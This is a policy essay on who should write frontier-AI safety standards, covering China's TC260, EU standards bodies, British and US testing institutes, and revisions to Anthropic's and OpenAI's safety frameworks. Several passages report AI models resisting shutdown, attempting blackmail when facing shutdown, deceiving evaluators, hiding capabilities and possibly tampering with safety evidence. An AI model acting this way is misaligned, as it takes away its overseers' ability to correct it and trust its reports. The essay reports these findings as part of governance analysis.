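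That mix suits a guide on using AI better than it would suit a rule on frontier models. The named companies include Alibaba Cloud, which develops the Qwen models, but not DeepSeek or Zhipu, which make two of China's strongest open models. The list ends with "and others", so either may have taken part.

Companies also bring their interests, which are hard to separate from their knowledge. Under the draft guide, an organisation should grade the risk of its AI application on a five-grade scale, then check that every supplier and operator has a security "maturity" level at least as high. Any that fall short must improve or be replaced. This is reasonable advice for a hospital choosing software, but it also favours large, established suppliers, six of which helped to write it. For highly sensitive applications in public clouds, the drafters, including three companies that sell cloud services,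 recommend confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on it.

The text doesn't show that the companies asked for either provision, and an engineer with no stake might recommend both. TC260 could remove the doubt by excluding companies, but it would lose the people who run AI systems for millions of users. To check their influence, it relies instead on state bodies and state banks, which make up 16 of the 22 named drafters, and on the CAC official who chairs the committee.

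Europe manages the same trade-off differently. Its AI committee, JTC 21, belongs to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. According to a January 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, JTC 21's work covers ten standardisation requests under the EU's AI Act. National standards bodies nominate the experts, and the experts' employers, often companies, usually pay for their time. No regulator chairs the meetings. The European Commission exerts its influence before drafting, when it requests a standard, and afterwards, when it decides whether to recognise the result. Companies therefore help draft standards in both China and Europe, but the Chinese regulator is present during drafting, while the European one reads the text later.

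A government can also hire its own experts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023, has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use its testing software, Inspect.

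The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), is much weaker. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Anthropic's proposed law would start to cover developers once they spend $1 billion a year on research, 100 times CAISSI's budget. In April 2026 CAISSI's new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since.

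The United States has far more AI talent than Britain, so these problems come from political choices. Congress may reverse some of them. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. AISI shows that a state can acquire general expertise within about three years if it pays for it. But AISI does research and writes no binding standards, so its knowledge helps a drafting committee only if somebody passes it on.

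### What governments can see before release

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House interrupted that access by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

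The administration reversed its request after 17 days, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes as a softer stance on international safety efforts. Even in that short time, a company could finish testing a model and release it. Britain's testers had the same expertise throughout the interruption but less to work on.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a US access scheme, under which developers would give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, focuses on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Developers may still feel pressured to take part, since the government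 forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month.

Thirty days is probably long enough for cybersecurity, where testers can run a model against practice networks and soon see whether it breaks in. It is too short for a serious study of biological weapons, such as Anthropic's long and inconclusive laboratory trial. An inspection before release also comes too late for anything a model does during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

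A government can have access without its rule-writers learning much, because a standards committee can't use results it doesn't see. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reports that critics fear politics will skew or mute CAISI's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

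In a letter to the Senate in September, dozens of campaign groups, research organisations and consumer bodies complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do" (ARI (2026)). Sceptics use the same lack of insight to argue that government shouldn't write the rules. The signatories wanted binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, so that officials would no longer have to rely on what companies choose to disclose. Their remedy follows more directly from the problem, because rule-writers who lack information can ask for the power to obtain it.

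### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators gained much closer access to AI companies in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, the evaluation non-profit, would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

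These evaluators can watch a model while the company is still building and using it, which a 30-day inspection before release doesn't allow. They have also disagreed with the companies that host them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. A committee drafting a duty to write such reports would learn a lot from that dispute.

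But the arrangements are new and depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside review of its risk reports, and calls its own attempt an experiment. When the RSP requires such a review, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company shouldn't choose a team that depends entirely on work from AI developers. The second condition may be hard to meet, because few organisations have the skills and most of their potential clients are AI companies.

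Demand for reviewers is about to rise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new AI policy body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

Even an embedded evaluator may miss what a company learns from its customers. In an October reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. The company had described these attempts in a public report a few weeks earlier. This kind of evidence starts out in a company's own logs, and a committee normally learns of it only if the company publishes it.

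Open models partly solve this problem for governments, because anyone can download and test them without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyberattack skills. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. So a committee with no special access could still study, in full, cyber abilities that were at the public frontier about half a year before. It would be further behind the models that companies haven't released. Half a year is a tolerable delay for an annual document like the TC260 Framework, and a committee should still know what last winter's best models could do.

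### What Chinese bodies can see

In China, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it launches a generative AI service, according to CAICT. American and British regulators lack this power. The official Li Yangchun told CCTV News that the wider Chinese system combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Chinese officials therefore see something of a new model before the public does, although much of what they see comes from the company.

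The process has two important limits at the frontier. It covers only services offered to the public, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without triggering it. The national standard behind the assessments, GB/T 45654, is mostly about forbidden content, so an official could learn from an assessment how often a model refuses political questions but not whether it can hack into a power station.

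In version 3.0 of its Framework, TC260 complains that developers of closed models design the safety mechanisms on their own, under rules outsiders can't see and can hardly audit. With open models, users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix every copy. Many of China's leading models are open, so Chinese institutes can examine them thoroughly, but only after release.

A few channels partly make up for this. The director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory leads TC260's working group on AI security, and the laboratory has a policy of testing for extreme risks before release, according to GCSP, though that policy doesn't bind other developers. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed voluntary safety commitments that CAICT drafted, and 18 companies had disclosed how they were putting such commitments into practice. CAC staff can at least bring what the regulator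 learns to TC260. The CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre helped to draft both the January guide and version 3.0, and a Wang Zhiwei, presumably the official who complained about missing tests, is among the guide's 51 drafters.

Chinese authors still depend heavily on foreign publications for evidence of the most worrying AI behaviour. CAICT cites an experiment by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 84% of runs of a test scenario where it faced shutdown. Chinese experts clearly follow the research, but if American developers published less, a Chinese committee would know less about the frontier, however many engineers it had.

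### Measuring what a model can do

Even with a large staff and every record of its own models, Anthropic has had great trouble defining when one of them has automated AI research. It introduced a threshold in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into one level for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatically speeding up AI progress. After completely rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it changed the definition again in April and July.

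The remaining difficulty is partly conceptual. One way to cross the current threshold is for progress to double its normal rate. Anthropic compares the rate with what it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest progress over at least three generations of models to which AI contributed little. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling. AI now does much of the work, so the last period without its help is getting further away, and nobody can rerun 2026 without AI to see what would have happened.

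People can also disagree about what to count. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross this part of the threshold if AI merely makes up for slower growth in computing power. Someone who cares about how much AI contributes would say it does cross. Testing the model can't settle this, since both sides accept the same figures.

Anthropic also wants to track automated research in energy, robotics and weapons development. It started with AI research partly because it considered that field "more tractable to assess", but it has struggled with the threshold for AI research.

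Chinese experts report similar trouble. CAICT calls the available methods for identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate, partly because results depend on the setting and are hard to reproduce. Different institutes' results are difficult to compare, and the industry has no agreed safety benchmark. CAICT also says the probability of events such as AI-assisted chemical or biological attacks is hard to calculate. It can measure more ordinary faults, such as models making things up. In its tests, language models did this in more than 10% of their answers, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30%.

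The models themselves may make measurement harder. TC260 warns that some deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually produce much of the research behind its risk assessments. Reviewers would then have to consider whether a model had tampered with the evidence, and a larger committee wouldn't help much with that.

Governments have begun to build better tests. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data exclusive should make it harder for a model to score well by having seen the questions in training. In October, Scale, which supplies data to AI developers, partnered with CAISSI to publish DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk from models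 used in chemistry (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Here too, a public body gets its expertise from a firm with customers in the industry.

A benchmark like DualChem can rank models, but it will not easily show how much a model would help a real attacker. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge had the same weakness. Even AISI, probably the strongest government tester, published guidance in October on gaps in how developers and testers evaluate frontier models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Cyberattack skills are the main exception, because a break-in clearly succeeds or fails. AISI was also able to estimate, in months, the gap between open and closed models on these skills.

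### Which gaps belong to governments

A standards committee with Anthropic's staff, unreleased models and all its records would know far more about what the models do and how well the safeguards hold. It would still have to decide what counts as automating AI research, and it would have no better test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Governments can improve only the committee's knowledge of the models and safeguards. Washington could raise CAISI's budget and publish its findings, Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models, and the CAC could extend its assessments to dangerous abilities and to models in internal use. It is fair to criticize governments for failing to do these things, though the extent of the failure varies a lot by country.

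The measurement problem comes from the state of the science, and the sceptics' conclusion doesn't follow from it. A committee that can't define a precise threshold shouldn't write one into a standard, but giving the job to a developer that has had to rewrite its own definition twice in five months doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic doesn't ask for sole control either. It argues in the RSP that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. Until governments set this up, it suggests that independent bodies such as auditors and standards-setting organisations could do the reviewing.

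## Do companies revise their frameworks to suit commercial timing?

Even if a company knows more about its models than any committee, it may be the wrong party to write the rules that bind it. Critics charge that a company able to rewrite its own safety policy will do so once the policy becomes expensive to follow. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI: "What really governs their decisions is competitive pressure—not safety." In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology describes a narrower worry, that companies will downgrade a risk just as their models get close to it.

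Marcus's claim is about motives, which outsiders can rarely see. Bogen's is easier to check because it predicts that companies will loosen a duty shortly before one of their models would have triggered it, and the dates and texts of the disputed revisions are public.

### OpenAI's version 2

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 reasoning model. One of the two most criticized changes allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a risk area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

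To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back that up. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said of the new framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

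The conditions make the clause narrower than Tegmark's reaction suggests, but OpenAI judges most of them itself. A promise to stay ahead of a careless rival also guarantees little protection. If the rival's filters stopped 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and outsiders would find it hard to check. The duty to announce a change is more useful because it would give critics a specific decision to examine.

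The other disputed change was the removal of persuasion. In its 2023 beta, OpenAI had described a Critical level at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. By 2025 it had decided that persuasion didn't fit a framework about severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that much of the problem needs society-wide solutions. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that one has to wonder whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release.

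In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI's reasoning rather than its motive. OpenAI now tracks only risks whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz argues that a sufficiently persuasive model might talk people out of stopping it, so a harm that seems reversible might not be. This is a good argument against dropping the Critical level, but it doesn't show that OpenAI dropped it for money.

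Bogen's version of the charge holds only if o3 was close to a persuasion threshold that could have blocked its release. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that, in the areas it had tracked until then, its models had been safe to release because their capabilities were limited. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own models, but if it is right, the old persuasion category wouldn't have delayed o3, and removing it saved OpenAI some testing and possibly some trouble later.

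Goldman and Kahn also report that OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now release high-risk models with safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks this change made little practical difference, because both versions of the framework relied on safeguards to reduce the risk. Mowshowitz also considers the new thresholds for chemical and biological weapons stronger than the old ones.

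Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular use. This change was less noticed but probably saved OpenAI more work. Under version 2, a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable. OpenAI was releasing models more often by then, so skipping each test was more valuable. Mowshowitz warns that OpenAI's changelog is incomplete, so anyone looking for loosened requirements has to compare the two versions directly.

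OpenAI can sometimes avoid a duty without revising its framework. That same week, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Under version 2 of the framework, when it's unclear whether a model is covered, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

The framework became a serious constraint on OpenAI in August 2026, because of Astra's possible Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused some training and classified the model as Critical under the existing text, whereas a company that rewrites rules as soon as they become burdensome would have raised the threshold. OpenAI has promised a revision, so the critics may still be proved right, but it did not loosen the threshold in time for Astra to benefit.

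### Anthropic's insider footnote

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025. It narrowed the theft protections in ASL-3, the company's name for a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to launch with those safeguards.

Before version 2.2, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, according to its changelog. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover an engineer who works with the weights every day and decides to steal them with no foreign government involved,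 although few people are better placed to do so.

In the footnote, Anthropic promises to keep improving its protections but doesn't explain why it excluded these insiders. Some critics suspected that it couldn't meet the old standard in time. If it had failed to, version 2.2 would have required it to adopt interim measures that gave the same level of assurance or, if it couldn't, to withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also have had to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that such drastic steps would rarely be necessary. Outsiders can't tell whether it was about to fall short, because the evidence is in its internal security assessments.

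Of the disputed revisions, version 2.2 best fits Bogen's description. Its timing could be innocent, since people read a rule most carefully just before they have to follow it, and Anthropic's security staff may have noticed only in May that the old wording required more than anyone had intended. But a careful reading should also find places where a standard is too loose, and the only change in version 2.2 was to loosen this one.

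Critics' second complaint about the launch concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.2 of its policy described the model abilities that would require ASL-4 but left further detail about the safeguards to a future update. Anthropic replied that it had clearly specified the thresholds. That was true, but the complaint was also about the safeguards. By then the policy contained an easier promise, to describe the safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them.

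### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic gave up much more in Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, after releasing Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month. It had previously described the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, which implied that it would stop if its safeguards couldn't keep up. Version 3.0 drops that language, turns security strong enough to stop thieves backed by a foreign state into a recommendation for the whole industry, and no longer mentions nuclear weapons, radiological weapons or cyber operations.

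The old commitment was always conditional. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version greatly broadened the clause, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections, though Anthropic promised to press the US government to act in that case. OpenAI introduced a broadly similar competitor clause six months later.

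Williams and Freund report a second reason for version 3.0, besides the argument about careless rivals setting the pace. Crossing a threshold could force Anthropic into very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that its models hadn't crossed it. This comes close to conceding the critics' point, since it implies that cost can influence how a company applies its own rules. Anthropic's remedy was to remove the penalty so that it could be more honest about the risk, while a critic might have preferred to give the decision to someone else.

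Anthropic also said that it had met ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", but it feared that the safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It wanted to restructure the policy before reaching those levels, and it chose not to define the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the main change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else has done so first. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first. They later saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company relying on the clause would be tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They add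 that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic tightened some duties in the same version. It added regular risk reports and a risk category for models that could sabotage the training of their successors. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost is comparable. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats. The company had excluded sophisticated insiders nine months earlier, just before a launch. This would make sense if it had needed more time in May 2025, but a reader of version 2.2 would have learned only that the standard had changed.

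The nearest launch is unlikely to explain the date of version 3.0. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He must have started well before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and even longer before Opus 4.6. This weakens the idea that Anthropic rewrote the policy to get one particular model out. It also means a senior employee spent about a year arguing internally for dropping a commitment that many outsiders still believed was firm.

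The revision began to matter in November 2026. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically sped up AI progress would have required, at a minimum, security against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic expected to have to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks. In version 3.0, it kept roughly the same threshold but committed only to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently said it meets this threshold, although the company was more cautious in its securities filing early in November. The old policy might not have stopped Anthropic, because the escape clause was available, but the company would have had to meet a demanding security standard or explain publicly why it was making an exception.

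No revision by Google DeepMind seems to have caused a comparable dispute. The changes it announced in September 2025 and April 2026 mostly added things to test or review. The company faces the same commercial pressures as its rivals, so those pressures don't always lead to looser frameworks.

### Costs the companies accepted

Amodei answered the charge at length in October 2026, after Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic. They included version 3.0 of the RSP and a separate compliance framework that Calvin considers weaker than the RSP. According to Mowshowitz, who reprints the reply, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, all involving lobbying and public statements. He defended both policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

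Amodei also listed decisions from the past year that he says helped safety and cost Anthropic money. They include supporting California's Senate Bill 53, refusing to sell to companies based in China, aggressively blocking biological requests and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

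Most items on the list provide little evidence about whether the RSP itself can constrain Anthropic. The biological safeguards are the exception. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with its ASL-3 standard, so here a written rule led to work the company might otherwise have put off.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and it didn't offer a model of that class to the general public until June. Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy two months before the restricted launch, so it was more cautious than the policy required. This counts against the idea that it loosens its rules to release models sooner. However, a customer or regulator who read only the policy couldn't have predicted the delay or counted on another one.

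On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced further delays. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Separately, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Amodei wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

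Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

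Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it was announced, 11 days after they began trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price. Anyone who infers commercial motives from timing could point to the share offering, since Anthropic had just raised $81 billion and no longer had to worry about unsettling it. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days before that, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A pause would help with that criticism. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

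Both explanations could be true, and Anthropic's strategy makes them unusually hard to separate. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread through the industry more effectively when the company setting the example is also in the lead. On that view, almost anything that helps Anthropic commercially also helps safety, so the company can give a sincere safety reason for nearly every convenient revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay in front also encourages everyone else to race.

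The pause shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay that no rule requires. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it, so the pause doesn't show that the company would keep a written commitment that conflicted with its interests. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time.

Anthropic has also met at least one voluntary goal ahead of schedule. In its Roadmap, it promised to build an internal method for finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons by January 2027. The method had to perform at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic finished in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company judged its own success, but it compared the method with the results of bounties it ran between April and September.

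### Why closeness in time proves little

Frontier developers launch models so often that almost any revision will come out near a launch. Suppose a company releases a model every L days, and critics count a revision as suspicious if it falls within w days of a launch, before or after. The suspicious periods then cover 2w of every L days, so a revision published on a random date has this chance of looking suspicious:

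p = 2w / L

With a launch every six weeks and a window of one week, p is 14/42, or one in three.

The more often a company revises its framework, the more likely it is that a revision will fall near a launch by chance. Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times. If it had picked the dates at random and launched a model every six weeks, the chance that at least one revision fell within a week of a launch would be 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%. Critics looking for a coincidence would almost certainly find one. Even five or more of the eight revisions would fall that close to a launch about 9% of the time by luck alone.

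Critics also count business events such as funding rounds and stock market listings. If those also came every six weeks, independently of launches, the chance that a random date fell within a week of either would rise to 5/9, or 56%. Real launches tend to cluster, so the suspicious periods overlap and the actual figures are somewhat lower.

The closer a revision falls to a launch, the harder it is to attribute the timing to chance. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework one day before o3, and with a launch every 42 days, a random date would fall within a day of one only about 5% of the time. Anthropic's version 2.2 came eight days before Claude Opus 4, which is much less remarkable because a random date has a 38% chance of falling that close to a launch, or 19% if only the days before a launch count.

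A revision published close to a model launch is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because even a developer with good motives has reason to update its rules before releasing the model they will govern. Publishing them a month later would look worse. Suppose, to use invented figures, that companies with commercial motives revise within a week of a launch 60% of the time, and companies without them do so 40% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then learns that a revision fell within a week of a launch, should raise the probability of a commercial motive from 50% to 60%. The increase will be similarly small whenever both kinds of company have nearly the same reasons to publish before a launch.

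### What would be better evidence

Comparing what the old and new texts would have required of the next model is more informative than comparing dates. If the old text would have delayed the model and the new one allowed its release, the critics have a good case, even if the revision came out three months before the launch. Anthropic's version 2.2 may be an example, but only the company has the security assessments needed to determine that. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework probably isn't one, at least for o3.

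Drafting records would help too. A change first proposed a year before a launch is less suspicious than one first proposed after a model had failed a test. Karnofsky volunteered that information about version 3.0, but companies don't routinely publish it. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to see when staff proposed a change and which test results they had at the time, if the companies let them review policy changes.

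Companies could also make the question less important by promising that any loosened duty will apply only to models whose training begins after they publish the change. Under that rule, Anthropic couldn't have used version 2.2 for Claude Opus 4, and nobody would have needed to guess why it had changed the footnote. The company would lose some ability to correct real mistakes quickly, although it could still tighten a rule at once.

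### Governments have motives too

Government standard-setters should face the same test. In version 3.0 of its Framework, TC260 calls promoting AI development the first priority. A government that wants its AI industry to grow has much the same reason as developers to favor lenient standards, and Chinese technology companies also help write TC260's documents.

TC260 has published every version of the Framework during the national cybersecurity week, which explains the date of 14 September 2026. The timing looks suspicious because it was shortly before talks between the United States and China that led to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the Chinese government may well have liked the idea of arriving with a new safety document. But world leaders meet at the United Nations every September, so whatever TC260 publishes that week will come out shortly before a major diplomatic event.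 Diplomacy could still have influenced the contents.

In spring 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained about a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Goldman and Kahn report that the draft had changed testing for risks such as disinformation and harm to democracy from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion around the same time. The code's drafters had no model to launch. They may have concluded independently that such risks are too vague to test, which would make OpenAI's decision look more defensible. Or they may have given way to companies that lobbied them, in which case giving the job to a public body didn't keep commercial pressure out.

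A company has a reason to loosen its own framework when following it becomes expensive. TC260 has less reason to loosen its Framework, because the document isn't binding and developers can ignore the costly parts. China's mandatory standards do impose costs, but officials can't easily relax one in the week before a launch, since a revision has to go through consultation and approval. However, a regulator that wants to help a company can choose not to enforce the standard, which leaves critics no new version to compare with the launch date.

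## Can a law set the duty and leave the technical detail to a faster document?

Legislators can pass a law that contains only a general duty, such as keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and leave the tests, thresholds and safeguards to a document that can be revised without another vote. The European Union, California and New York have tried this for AI, and parts of China's hierarchy of documents work the same way.

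Setting the duty in law and leaving the technical detail to a separate document gives sceptics of government detail that can change quickly, and gives critics of the companies a duty that no company can remove. But the second document may come late, or the companies may end up writing it to suit themselves.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in areas like risk management, data quality and human oversight. The detail was supposed to come from European technical standards, called harmonised standards. If a company follows one, regulators presume that it has met the matching part of the law. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show in some other way that it complies.

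The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these texts in May 2023 and gave them until 30 April 2025. That would have given companies 15 months to work with the finished standards before the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In October 2025, with the main standards still unfinished, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, including letting some drafts skip the final vote. They hoped to publish by the end of 2026, about 20 months late and several months after companies would have had to comply.

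Several things slowed JTC 21. The Commission made its request more than a year before the Act was final, so the drafters began writing standards for a law that was still changing. They also couldn't simply adopt existing international standards, which mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. And the committee works by consensus among hundreds of experts, and national bodies vote on the result.

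The EU then changed the law's deadlines, but not its duties, to fit the standards. The Commission proposed the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The amendment delayed the date for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Some other high-risk duties are now delayed until August 2028.

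Even this postponement took seven months, and the Council finished only about five weeks before the original deadline of August 2026. A company that had spent money to meet that deadline was worse off than one that had gambled on a delay.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the EU wasted the opportunity. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If that is right, finished standards will only make excessive duties clearer. But the delay has a downside whatever one thinks of the duties, because the people they were meant to protect will go without that protection for 16 more months.

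This design did badly on speed, because the document that was supposed to be quick delayed the law. The case is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because high-risk duties depend mainly on what a system is used for, and a fairly simple program that ranks job applicants can fall under them. The EU chose a different document for the most capable general-purpose models.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". Until a harmonised standard is ready, they can show that they comply by following a code of practice.

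The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. Almost 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, could comment on successive drafts, but the chairs wrote the text. They started on 30 September 2024 and published the final Code 283 days later, on 10 July 2025. That was 69 days after the Act's deadline but 23 days before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026.

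The Code's drafters started more than a year after JTC 21 and finished long before it. They didn't need consensus or a vote by national standards bodies. They were also writing for a few dozen companies at most, several of which already had safety frameworks to borrow from. A standard for high-risk systems, by contrast, has to suit a bank, a hospital and a small software firm.

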